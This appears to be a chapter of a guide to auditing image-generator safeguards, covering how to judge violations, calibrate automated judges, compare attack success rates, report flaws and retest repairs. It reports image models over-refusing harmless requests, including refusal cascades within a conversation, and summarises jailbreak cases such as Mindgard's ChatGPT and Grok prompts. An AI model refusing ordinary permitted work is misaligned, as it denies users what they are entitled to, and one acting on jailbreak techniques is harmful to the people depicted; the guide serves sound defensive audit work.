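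Auditors should run the detector on genuine, unmarked photographs. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, a newsroom that checks 20,000 genuine photographs a week would get about 20 false alarms. Auditors should also try to copy a valid mark onto a genuine photograph, because anyone who can do this could make real evidence look artificial.

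## Judging the images and counting failures

Larkfield's auditors could end their main test with up to 2,160 edited photographs, and someone has to judge which ones break the rule. That judgment can affect the result more than the choice of attack. When the RISE researchers switched to another automated judge, one earlier method's success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero.

### Turning a rule into a test

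Larkfield's rule covers edits that dress someone in underwear or swimwear that the original photograph doesn't show. Two careful people could still disagree about a towel, a sheer dress or a sports top that might be a bikini. The auditors can settle most of these cases in a short guide with a definition, example pictures that do and don't count, and a decision on each type of doubtful case found in a trial batch. They should then stop changing the guide so that early and late results are comparable.

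Judges may also need to see more than the generated image. They can't recognise a prohibited swimwear edit without the original photograph. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *OVERT* that judges may need the prompt to apply rules on privacy or discrimination, because the picture alone can look harmless.

Some images will be hard to classify however good the guide is. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore used three labels (no or weak violation, borderline, and explicit violation) and counted only explicit violations as successes. If an audit also reports the number of borderline images, readers who interpret the rule more strictly can count those as successes too.

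To find out whether the guide works, two or more people should label the same images separately. The share of images they agree on can be misleading when violations are rare. Two people who each labelled a random 10 per cent of images as violations would agree on 82 per cent by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A statistic called kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. If these two people agreed on 91 per cent of images, halfway between 82 and 100, their kappa would be 0.5.

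The RISE team labelled about 1,300 images. Agreement between labellers, measured by kappa, was between 0.46 and 0.57 for nudity, depending on which system had made the images. For DALL·E 3 images, it was 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate. The labellers had no detailed guide or examples, so better instructions might have raised these figures. They were also all on the team that wrote the paper, and outsiders might have judged the images differently. The team's tests of automated judges therefore measure how closely each program matched the team's own view.

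People can agree more closely than this. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people sorted 400 images into safe and unsafe with a kappa of 0.786, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They chose between only two labels and judged a different set of images, so the higher figure doesn't show that they were better judges. Auditors should report agreement measured before any discussion, because discussion is meant to remove disagreements.

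### Checking automated judges

Precision and recall measure how well a judge works. Precision is the share of flagged images that are real violations, and recall is the share of real violations that the judge flags. Low precision makes a system look less safe than it is, while low recall makes it look safer than it is.

Kharlapenko and colleagues compared several judges on 189 images from DALL·E 3, 53 of which people had labelled as explicit nudity. One judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, which was given written criteria that the team had refined in trial runs and then left unchanged. The other judges came from earlier studies. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

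| Judge | Images flagged | Real violations among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, with written criteria | 55 | 37 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| InternVL2 | about 120 | 42 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| CLIP-NSFW | 24 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| NudeNet | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

NudeNet and Gemini had the same precision, but NudeNet missed 49 of the 53 violations. An auditor who checked only accuracy, the share of images judged correctly, might not have noticed these misses. NudeNet judged 73 per cent of the images correctly, and a program that never flagged anything would have judged 72 per cent correctly.

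Gemini's results also varied from system to system. For nudity, its precision was 0.87 on images from Leonardo.ai but 0.56 on images from Nano Banana 2. One reason is that violations made up over half of the Leonardo.ai sample but only a quarter of the other. When violations are rarer, false alarms make up more of what a judge flags because there are more harmless images to misjudge. Precision also varied with the type of content, and was only 0.38 for graphic violence on Nano Banana 2. Auditors therefore need to check their judge on each system and each type of violation, preferably with images they didn't use to tune it.

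On a larger set of 582 images, Kharlapenko and colleagues found that raising Gemini's threshold for flagging an image from 0.7 to 0.8 increased precision from 0.70 to 0.95 but cut recall from 0.84 to 0.39. If people will review every flagged image, the lower threshold is better, because reviewers can discard false alarms but won't see the images the judge missed.

Some models refuse to score certain images. GPT-4.1, for example, refused to score more than 200 of the 582 images. If an auditor's software recorded a missing score as "no violation", the count of violations could leave out the most explicit images.

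Asking the same judge several times reduces only random errors. In OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0, each label is the consensus of ten judgments by an automated grader. The consensus is more stable than a single judgment, but if the grader consistently misreads a certain kind of picture, all ten judgments may be wrong.

Developers of other tests have also checked their judges against people, with mixed results. On the 400 images in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, three automated checkers agreed with the human labels 59.0, 73.5 and 89.2 per cent of the time, and the researchers used the best one. *FVH-Bench* (2026) compares automated scores from 1 to 5 with the average of three people's scores on 300 images. The rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.94, so the program and the people put the images in nearly the same order. The order would be the same even if the program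 scored every image a point too high, which would push many of them over the threshold, but the average error of 0.20 to 0.35 points rules this out.

### Correcting the count

Even a fairly good judge can distort a low failure rate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 images are violations, and the judge has a recall of 0.70 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless images. It will flag 14 violations and about 10 of the 980 harmless images, or 24 in all. The auditor would report a failure rate of 2.4 per cent, which is close to the true 2 per cent only because the six misses and ten false alarms partly cancel out.

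If the company then fixed the fault completely, the judge would still flag about ten of the next 1,000 images, so the fix would seem to have removed only slightly more than half of the violations.

Human reviewers could remove the false alarms by checking the 24 flagged images. Finding the six missed violations is harder because they are scattered among 976 unflagged images. A random sample of 100 has roughly an even chance of containing none of them. Auditors can improve the odds by sampling more heavily from images that scored just below the threshold, but they then need to correct for the uneven sampling when they estimate the total number of violations.

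Sometimes the judge flags too many images for people to check them all. RISE's judge counted 69.9 per cent of prompts for hateful images on DALL·E 3 as successful. Its precision for hate was 0.47 on a sample of human-labelled images, so the researchers multiplied the two figures and reported 32.9 per cent. This correction is rough because it removes the expected false alarms but doesn't add missed violations, and it applies a precision measured on single images to prompts that had three images each.

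### Rescoring earlier methods

Kharlapenko and colleagues ran three earlier attack methods with the kind of judge each had originally used, then rescored the same images with the calibrated Gemini judge. One method, Curiosity, had a success rate of 100 per cent according to its own judge and 0 per cent according to Gemini. For a reconstruction of another method, FGPI, the number of successful prompts fell from 55 out of 75 to 5.

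The success rate of the third method, RPG-RT, fell by less than the figures of 52 and 0.3 per cent suggest, because the first is a share of prompts and the second is a share of images. The three confirmed images could have come from three different prompts out of the 33, so the success rate per prompt could have been as high as 9 per cent.

These results don't prove the original papers' figures were wrong by the same amount. For example, the team had to rebuild FGPI from its published description because its code and training data weren't available. Gemini also misses some violations, and may have missed a few for Curiosity, which it scored at 0 per cent. But a judge that detects roughly seven in ten violations would have found some if the method really worked every time.

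A low score can be due to a model's defences rather than a bad judge. SneakyPrompt and two similar methods succeeded 92 to 100 per cent of the time when the team reproduced them on older open models. On DALL·E 3 all three scored zero, both by their own judges and when people checked the images. They seem to have failed because DALL·E 3 was better defended.

### What an attack success rate counts

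Researchers count attempts and successes differently when they calculate an attack success rate, so the same system can get different rates in different studies. If each image made from a prompt has a 5 per cent chance of being a violation, a study that makes one image per prompt will report a success rate of about 5 per cent. A study that makes three images per prompt and counts the prompt as successful if any of them is a violation will report about 14.3 per cent (1 − 0.95³).

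That calculation assumes every prompt is equally likely to work. Suppose instead that 5 prompts in 100 always produce a violation and the other 95 never do. The rate would stay at 5 per cent however many times the auditor tried each prompt. Readers can't work out from a single-try average how often a persistent attacker would succeed. For that, the auditor has to repeat each prompt and publish the results for each one.

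The Larkfield audit will test each of its 720 combinations of photograph, instruction and language three times, making 2,160 requests. If it finds 60 violations, the failure rate per request will be 2.8 per cent. The rate per combination would also be 2.8 per cent if the violations came from 20 combinations that failed every time, but 8.3 per cent if they came from 60 combinations that failed once each. The company might repair these two faults quite differently, since a fault that appears every time is easier to reproduce and trace.

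The choice of denominator can change the headline failure rate as much as the number of tries can. In the Images 2.0 test, the 27 violations that got past both of OpenAI's layers were 3.9 per cent of the violations the model generated, but 0.9 per cent of all the images. The first figure measures how often the filters miss a violation. The second also depends on how often the model generates one, so it is closer to the risk that a user sees a violation.

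### Why rates from different studies can't be ranked

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each study measures its quantity accurately. They liken breaking the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, which would be unfair however many patients were added.

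Their main example comes from language models, but the problem is the same for images. An earlier study reported that its new attack succeeded 89 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for an established one. But the new attack was tried 392 times on each harmful request, with eight responses at each of 49 settings, while the established one was tried only once. An attack that works just 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

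Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often plain requests succeed through repetition alone, without any attack. They took 160 plain requests from another study and sent each one 50 times to a version of Meta's Llama 2, with the model set to vary its answers widely. At least one response counted as a success for 83 per cent of the requests. The best of 17 attack methods in the other study had scored 88 per cent on that model with about 50 tries. Different judges produced the two figures, so the gap between them means little. Researchers who allow an attack many tries should give plain requests the same number, or they may credit the attack with successes that come from repetition.

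The starting prompts can also spoil a comparison. Some of the 160 supposedly harmful requests, such as those for tips on using adult dating apps, wouldn't be prohibited under any reasonable reading of the companies' policies. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answered all ten would look very unsafe by this measure.

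Using the same judge for every system doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose two systems each produce violations half the time, and a judge is right about 80 per cent of the results from both. On the first system, it catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 30 per cent of harmless results, so it reports a failure rate of 60 per cent. On the second, it catches 76 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 16 per cent of harmless results, so it reports 46 per cent. The first system appears much worse, although both are equally unsafe, because the judge misses fewer of its violations and wrongly flags more of its harmless results.

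Overall success rates also depend on the mix of content tested. On DALL·E 3, RISE's success rate was about 33 per cent for hateful images but 0.9 per cent for self-injury.

Comparing failure rates from different tests can mislead, as OpenAI's own figures show. In its September test, the rate of undetected violations was 1.09 per cent for the newer Sunburst model and 1.64 per cent for Images 2.0 on the same prompts, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Images 2.0 had scored 0.9 per cent on a different test in April, and comparing Sunburst with that figure would make the newer model look slightly worse. OpenAI doesn't explain why the Images 2.0 figure nearly doubled between the two tests.

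Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define what they are measuring, check that complying with each prompt would break the rule, and report the judge's errors separately for each system and attack. They also found that many studies don't record enough detail for anyone to correct a comparison afterwards. An audit that keeps the result of every try avoids this problem because other people can recalculate the rate using their own definition.

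### Counting harmless requests that the system refuses

A generator that refused every request would pass any audit that counted only violations. A real product could improve its safety score by refusing more requests, but its users would get fewer of the legitimate pictures they want.

Some tests count a refusal and a harmless picture as the same result, so they don't show whether a safeguard stopped the request or the model just drew something else. *UniSAFE* (2026) reports a combined "non-harmful rate" on which GPT-5 did better than Gemini 2.5, but most of GPT-5's non-harmful results were refusals. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026), Hoag, Modas and colleagues asked 14 models for famous characters, celebrities and logos, and recorded separately whether the model refused, returned a picture without the protected subject, or returned one with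 it.

But refusing a hostile request is usually correct. To find wrongful refusals, auditors must send harmless requests, including some that resemble prohibited ones. Cheng and colleagues built a set of 4,600 such prompts. Several systems refused one that asks for a tutorial on destroying things with fireworks in the video game Minecraft. The researchers tested five systems on a smaller selection of these prompts and on 1,785 plainly harmful ones. In the table, a safe response to a harmful prompt is either a refusal or a harmless picture.

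| System, tested in 2025 | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts with a safe response |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, strictest setting | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |

Safer systems generally refused more harmless prompts, but DALL·E 3's API was safer than both Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro and also refused fewer harmless prompts than either. In the category of illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro refused a larger share of harmless prompts (72.5 per cent) than of harmful ones (58.4 per cent). Its filter may have been reacting to details that had little to do with whether the request was harmful.

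These refusal rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, because the researchers chose prompts that looked dangerous and kept those that another model tended to refuse. Such prompts are useful for comparing safeguards, and researchers still use them. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) describes a new safeguard that wrongly blocked 5.27 per cent of them on an old version of Stable Diffusion, fewer than any of the six alternatives tested. The safeguard had first been adapted using 200 prompts from the same collection, so it might do worse on unfamiliar ones.

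*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of stereotypes, tested current products with much milder requests for everyday scenes, such as a person sprinting on a track. Of 5,493 requests, GPT Image 2 returned no picture for 0.3 per cent and Nano Banana 2 for 21.2 per cent. Most of Nano Banana 2's missing pictures were for prompts connected with race, religion or profession, although the prompts were written to leave out the stereotyped detail. Some may have been missing because of technical faults, and prompts based on known stereotypes are not typical of what people ask for, but a gap this large would still matter to anyone choosing between the two products. Nano Banana 2 was not stricter in every area, since RISE got more confirmed nudity from it than from GPT Image 2.

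Companies don't always publish how often their safeguards wrongly refuse requests. OpenAI tracked wrongful refusals alongside violations for GPT-4o's image generator in 2025, but its system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give safety results only for hostile prompts. Readers of those cards can't tell whether the newer safeguards block more legitimate requests.

Auditors should send harmless requests in separate conversations from hostile ones. *The Violation State* (2026) reports that after a chat assistant had refused an image request, it refused 116 of 120 harmless image requests in the same conversations, including all 30 requests for a picture of a coffee cup. It refused none of 40 in fresh conversations. An auditor who sent a long list of requests in one chat could therefore record one real refusal and dozens more caused by the first, which would overstate both how safe the system is and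 how often it wrongly refuses.

For Tidy, the 240 harmless edits should include ordinary jobs, such as brightening a face, and edits close to the rule, such as changing the colour of a swimsuit the person is already wearing. The auditors should report the two groups separately. If Tidy refused 2 of 120 ordinary edits and 48 of 120 close ones, the overall rate of 21 per cent would not show that most customers would hardly notice the problem, while a swimwear shop might find the product useless.

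## Reporting failures and retesting the repair

Details of a newly found failure can help a company repair its image generator, but they can also help other people misuse it. Auditors usually deal with this through coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can repair a flaw before telling the public, on agreed terms. The work has eight steps:

1. Save the evidence, as far as the law allows.
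2. Repeat the request to measure how often the failure happens.
3. Record the product's version and how the request reached it.
4. Find out who else has the same flaw.
5. Report it to everyone who can repair it.
6. Agree on a date for publication.
7. Test the repair.
8. Publish the result.

If people are already using the flaw to make fake nude images from photographs of strangers, the auditor should warn the company at once and send the details later.

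### Saving the evidence and repeating the failure

Auditors need to save the evidence first, because a company can change a filter overnight and nobody may then be able to show that the failure happened. They need the exact request, any uploaded picture, the rest of the conversation, the settings, the result and the time. Some companies also number each conversation so that their staff can look it up. Microsoft requests this number in the rules of its *Copilot Bounty Program* for any report about its Copilot assistant.

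If an image may be illegal, the auditor should follow the lawyer's written procedure instead and not repeat the request, since that could create another illegal image. The company's security team may not be able to accept the report. Microsoft's team, for example, cannot accept reports about sexual images of children and directs people to the reporting feature inside the product or to a separate web form.

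For lawful images, the next step is to find out how often the failure happens. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains why the company's staff sometimes can't reproduce a failure even from a well-written report with a clear video. Closely related models can respond differently, and a flaw can disappear and return as the company adjusts a model. When the staff can't reproduce the failure, they don't know whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the failure happens only about once in a hundred tries. At that rate, they would need about 300 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. If the report gives the number of tries as well as the number of failures, they don't have to guess how often the failure happens.

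A flaw can be harmful even if attempts to exploit it rarely succeed. In *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, OpenAI (2026) invites reports of hidden text that hijacks another person's AI agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. That threshold may be sensible when an attacker gets one chance at each victim, but someone using an image generator can try again after a failed attempt.

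### Finding everyone who needs to know

If a report names only the model, the company may have to search several products for the fault. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers need to know the model, its version, the access route and the user's location, because location can affect which laws apply. Most reporting forms have a field for the model's name but leave the other details to free text or omit them. Auditors can often narrow down the fault by sending the same request through both the app and the API.

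One product may also involve several companies. Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI, so an auditor who gets a prohibited picture from a Microsoft product may have to contact both.

Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones. To check whether other companies' systems share a flaw, an auditor would have to send them hostile requests, which may break the companies' terms of service. An auditor without permission can still warn those companies and let them run the test.

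Each extra person who receives a report makes an early leak more likely. As a precaution, auditors can send a short notice first and share the request that triggers the flaw only with someone who can repair it.

### What a good report contains

Longpre and Appel propose a standard report that identifies the system, gives times, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policy it breaks, and includes labels to help the company set priorities. They also recommend reporting how often the bad result appears. People who receive reports told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues that they also need to know whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to.

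Suppose the Larkfield auditors notice a harmless flaw while testing Tidy. Larkfield's logo is a red lighthouse in a blue circle, and Tidy is not supposed to add it to customers' pictures, because the pictures would then look like official advertisements. Larkfield agrees to 120 extra requests, and the auditors send this report.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | Tidy adds the Larkfield logo to photographs when the request comes through the API. The app refuses the same request. |
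| Rule broken | "Tidy does not add the Larkfield logo to customers' pictures." |
| System | Tidy 4.1, British account, standard moderation setting. |
| Times | First seen on 19 January 2027 at 14:10. Repeated on 20 January between 09:00 and 11:30. |
| How to reproduce it | Upload a landscape photograph and type "Add the Larkfield logo to the sky." |
| Frequency | API: 41 of 60 results contained the logo (20 photographs, three tries each). App: 0 of 60. |
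| Judging | Two people compared each result with the official logo. They disagreed about two results, which the auditors did not count. |
| Evidence | Request numbers for all 120 tries, with the results in an encrypted folder. No people appear in the photographs. |
| Likely harm | Low. Someone could pass off a picture as a Larkfield advertisement, and would need no special skill to do so. |
| Possible cause | The app may have a check that the API lacks. The auditors have not confirmed this. |
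| Others affected | Brightcard, a greeting-card website that uses Tidy's API. The auditors have not contacted it yet. |
| Publication | Nothing published so far. Proposed date: 19 March 2027, after a retest. |
| Contact | The lead auditor's name, email address and telephone number. |

The entry on the cause is labelled as a guess so that Larkfield's engineers keep looking after they have examined the API. The zero for the app is as useful to them as the 41 for the API, because it shows that the company already has a working safeguard.

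### Standard forms and shared routing

Reporting one flaw to five companies can mean filling in five different forms. *Position: In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard flaw report and rules of conduct for researchers. AI companies would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and offer a safe harbour to people who follow the rules. Shared infrastructure would pass reports to everyone affected.

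Longpre and Appel, two of the paper's 34 authors, describe this infrastructure as a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would send each report to the relevant model developers, app makers, hosting sites and government agencies, and later to the public. For sensitive flaws, it would set the waiting period before publication and handle companies' requests for more time. They also want companies to let people report anonymously and discuss the repair as it progresses, which an ordinary company email address does not support.

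FLARE-AI, released in 2026, is an attempt to build part of this. Its developers first surveyed 12 reporting systems from AI companies, security organisations and public databases of AI incidents. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Only 3 of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, so researchers who fear losing their accounts could be deterred from reporting. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. The longest belonged to MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI, but only 15 of its fields were compulsory. The US government's cybersecurity agency had a shorter form, but it may have taken more work to complete because 18 to 20 fields were compulsory. Only one system, the AI Incident Database, gave guidance on reporting sexual images of children, which reporters can't safely attach as evidence.

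FLARE-AI's form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves sexual images of children. A yes to the third question stops the normal process and brings up guidance on which authorities to contact. The first two answers determine which later questions appear. Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30.

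The reporter can download the finished report and send it privately, or have FLARE-AI send it to selected companies, agencies and databases. By default the service keeps no copy, which reduces the risk that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers.

Security researchers tested early versions of the system by reporting real flaws they had found before. The developers then fixed problems such as unclear terms, but they have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. A shared form can't make a company act on the reports it receives. It would save the most time when one flaw affects many products and the reporter doesn't know whom to tell.

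### Why bug bounties often exclude prohibited images

Many technology companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, but a method of producing prohibited images usually doesn't qualify.

| Company | Payment for prohibited images | Where to report them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (terms announced in March 2026) | Jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) are excluded. OpenAI may pay for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific repair. | The safety bounty, if the flaw might meet that exception |
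| Google (programme launched in October 2025) | None | The reporting feature inside each product |
| Microsoft (terms updated in April 2026) | Typically none | The security team's website, under "AI derived harm" |

Google told researchers that it wanted to hear about content problems but didn't consider a bounty the right way to handle them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

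In its earlier review of the first year of AI bounties, Google had given three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. Jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, so the harm is hard to assess. It is also hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters when only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. Finally, any model may have an unlimited number of them. OpenAI made a similar argument in the older terms of its program on Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bounties, where it said that model safety problems are not separate bugs that a company can fix directly.

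The first reason is weak for image generators. Someone who makes a nude picture of a colleague in their own session still harms the colleague, who may never have used the product. OpenAI's exception for "user harm" would therefore be clearer if it also mentioned the people in the pictures.

The other two reasons are stronger. One of RISE's strategies could produce hundreds of working prompts, and a company that paid for each would be rewarding quantity. It could instead pay once for each general weakness, but somebody would still have to decide which prompts exploited the same one. As narrower alternatives, Google planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks, and OpenAI runs occasional private bounties on particular harms, such as biological weapons.

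Bug bounty programs are better suited to leaks. Microsoft pays between $250 and $30,000 for security flaws in Copilot. It rates the recovery of confidential training data as "important", the second-highest level, but the recovery of public data as "low". It doesn't treat the exposure of an AI system's hidden instructions as a vulnerability. An auditor who finds both a leak and a prohibited image should report them separately, or the leak may end up in a queue for content complaints.

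### Mindgard's reports on ChatGPT

In 2026 the security firm Mindgard reported two problems with ChatGPT's images. The first was the method of sexualising real people that it disclosed on 28 January and published 22 days later. The second was that a small change to a prompt people were already sharing as a joke made ChatGPT produce violent and sexual pictures. The main account of the second is a BBC report, which Capital FM republished as *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*.

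| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Mindgard sent OpenAI its findings and received only an automated reply. |
| May or June | OpenAI apparently tried to block the prompt. Mindgard easily got round the block. |
| By 18 June | The BBC contacted OpenAI, which said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". |
| 18 June | The BBC published its report without the prompt. Mindgard said that small changes to the prompt still produced disturbing images. OpenAI was still adding protections. |
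| 14 July | Axios reported that the same prompt also worked on Grok. |

The first two entries rely on Mindgard's account, and the attempted block is only what its researchers believe happened. But the BBC saw the method work and some of the images, and OpenAI did not dispute the flaw. It isn't clear whether Mindgard tried the last variants before or after OpenAI added its new safeguards, so they may show only that the earlier block was too narrow, not that the later repair failed.

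OpenAI took more action after a journalist called than after Mindgard's report. The company may already have been working on a fuller repair, but Mindgard had received only an automated reply and couldn't know that. Mindgard lacked a named person to discuss the repair with. A better reporting form would hardly have helped, because the report had already reached the right company.

Similarly, OpenAI said it had fixed the January flaw, but in June Mindgard showed the BBC a new image of the same kind, made with a different approach.

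Shared routing might have helped with Grok. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) appeared about two months after Mindgard's report to OpenAI, and the prompt had still worked on Grok the weekend before. SpaceXAI did not respond to Axios' request for comment. When Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused it, and Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Both could be right, since a prompt that works once in ten tries will be refused six times in a row more than half the time. Neither side published a count of successes and tries, which would have shown how serious the flaw was.

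### Agreeing a date and testing the repair

A publication date gives the company a deadline and limits how long the auditor waits for an answer. Google requires anyone who wants a reward to give reasonable notice before publishing, but it doesn't try to control what they publish afterwards. Its slogan is "we buy bugs, not silence". Auditors should propose a date in their first message and say what they will do if nobody replies.

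How long auditors should wait before publishing a flaw depends on what the delay can achieve. A company that runs its own generator can repair it for every customer at once, so waiting a few weeks may protect many people. For an open-weight model, a repair won't reach copies that people have already downloaded, but a delay still gives websites and apps that offer the model time to add filters.

Once the company reports a repair, the auditor should test the original request, new versions of it, and harmless requests that resemble it. The retest should use the same settings, number of tries and judging guide as the original test. Larkfield's auditors would also need new permission, because their scope covers only Tidy 4.1.

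Auditors can check whether the company has dealt with the reported case by repeating the original request, but they have to repeat it enough times. If the request caused the failure 1 per cent of the time, they would have a 55 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 60 tries even if the company had changed nothing.

New versions of the original request show whether the company repaired the weakness or just blocked one wording, as seems to have happened at first with Mindgard's prompt. The auditors should write these versions before the repair, try them on the old system, and keep them from the company until the retest is over. Otherwise its engineers could block these wordings too, perhaps without meaning to cheat. Someone who didn't write the original request should write some of the new versions, because one person's variations tend to be alike. The auditors should also try other access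 routes and languages, and give all the requests to the company afterwards.

Auditors also send the repaired generator harmless requests, to check whether the repair makes it refuse things ordinary users ask for. They need a count of refusals from before the repair to tell which ones are new.

For the logo flaw, the retest through the API might produce these results.

| 60 requests of each kind | Tidy 4.1 | Tidy 4.2, after the repair |
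|---|---|---|
| Original request for the logo | 41 logos | 0 logos |
| New wordings of the request | 38 logos | 9 logos |
| Harmless edits to photographs of real lighthouses | 1 refused | 24 refused |

Retesting only the original request would have made the flaw seem repaired. The new wordings show that the repair is incomplete, and the last row shows that it has also made Tidy refuse many edits to people's seaside photographs, perhaps because a new output filter reacts to any lighthouse. Larkfield would do better to compare each result with the original photograph and block only logos that Tidy has added.

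If a retest fails, the auditors should send the company the new results and consider extending the deadline. They can also publish on the agreed date, state that the repair is incomplete, and leave out the requests that still work. If the retest succeeds, they should keep the requests and run them again on the next version, because flaws can return when a company changes a model.

### Deciding what to publish

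Auditors can almost always safely publish which rule and version they tested, how many tries they made, how many failed, who judged the images, and when the company replied, because readers can't use these details to produce prohibited pictures. It is harder to decide whether to publish working prompts and programs that can find new ones.

Three of the studies described earlier handled this differently. Villa and colleagues told OpenAI about the rewritten prompts that ChatGPT was leaking, and published their timing method along with six countermeasures. The conference proceedings also include their artifact appendix, which describes the study's supporting materials for other researchers. The original services have since closed, so the details are now more useful to researchers than to attackers.

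Wang and colleagues, who developed GenBreak, planned to give their attack prompts only to people who left contact details and explained why they wanted them. This requirement discourages casual misuse and leaves a record, though applicants can lie. The protection is partial because the paper's appendix prints several of the prompts used to train the attacking model. The release plan also doesn't include warning the three commercial services where the prompts worked.

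White Circle, the company behind RISE, shared its results with some AI laboratories through mutual contacts, according to the news site Infobae. It also planned to publish the code of its attack program so that developers could repeat the tests and strengthen their safeguards. Releasing code is in one way riskier than releasing a list of prompts, because a company can block the listed prompts, but a search program can look for new ones after each repair. White Circle stressed that RISE runs on publicly available models and doesn't need the most advanced equipment.

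There is still a good case for publishing more. Other researchers can't check a result without the materials behind it. Kharlapenko and colleagues had to rebuild one earlier attack from its description, so they could not be sure how inaccurate its original success rate was. Sharing through mutual contacts leaves out small developers without such contacts, whose safeguards may be weaker. Developers can use attack prompts to train better filters, which was one of GenBreak's stated aims. Publicity can also speed up a repair, as the BBC's call to OpenAI suggests.

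Secrecy may also protect less than it seems to. The BBC withheld Mindgard's prompt, but two weeks later Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) described the general technique. Mindgard had made a small change to a joke prompt that had already spread widely, so other people could have made the same change.

The main argument for withholding details of a flaw is that the people most at risk can't protect themselves. When researchers publish a flaw in ordinary software, its users can often install an update or stop using the program, but someone whose photograph is online can do neither. For sexual images of real people, this is a strong reason to withhold working prompts until a repair has passed a retest, and afterwards to share them only with developers and researchers whose identity and purpose have been checked. The argument is much weaker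 for a flaw like Tidy's logo, where the auditors could publish everything after giving Larkfield and Brightcard time to respond.

Search programs can be released in part. White Circle could publish RISE's code but withhold the human-written strategy and advice on which its success largely depends. Anyone could then examine how the search works, and White Circle could give the withheld parts to researchers who need to reproduce the results.

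## What an audit without failures establishes

A clean audit, meaning one that found no failures of the kind it tested for, can't prove that a generator never breaks the rule in question, because the next request might have made it do so. The audit can put an upper limit on how often the generator is likely to break the rule. That limit depends on how many requests the auditors sent, how they chose them and how well they judged the results.

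### How high the failure rate could still be

Suppose a generator produces a violation for a fraction p of requests. The probability that n independent requests all pass is then (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, only about one audit in 23,000 would get through 1,000 requests without a failure, so a clean result would be strong evidence against that rate. At 0.1 per cent, about 37 per cent of such audits would be clean, so a clean result would be consistent with that rate.

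Statisticians commonly rule out any rate that would give a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate left is the 95 per cent upper limit. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 1,000 tests produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.3 per cent. For n clean tests, the limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred clean tests therefore give a limit of about 3 per cent, and 10,000 give about 0.03 per cent.

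A limit of 0.3 per cent is less reassuring if attackers keep trying. If the true failure rate were 0.1 per cent, auditors could easily send 1,000 requests without seeing a failure, but an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of getting the prohibited picture.

The limit also means less if a company chooses which audits to publish. At a true failure rate of 0.3 per cent, about one in 20 audits of 1,000 requests will find no failures by luck. A company that commissioned 20 such audits would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one report without failures, so readers need to know how many it commissioned.

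### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the auditors drew their requests at random, that the results are independent of each other, and that the judge recognises every violation.

Auditors can rarely draw hostile requests at random, because they have no list of everything attackers send. They usually write their own, so the limit applies only to requests like the ones they wrote. Suppose 5 per cent of real hostile requests are of a kind the auditors never tried, such as instructions written on a photograph. If all of those get through, the true failure rate could be as high as 5.3 per cent after 1,000 clean tests of the other kinds. A company can reduce this problem by letting auditors draw requests from its logs.

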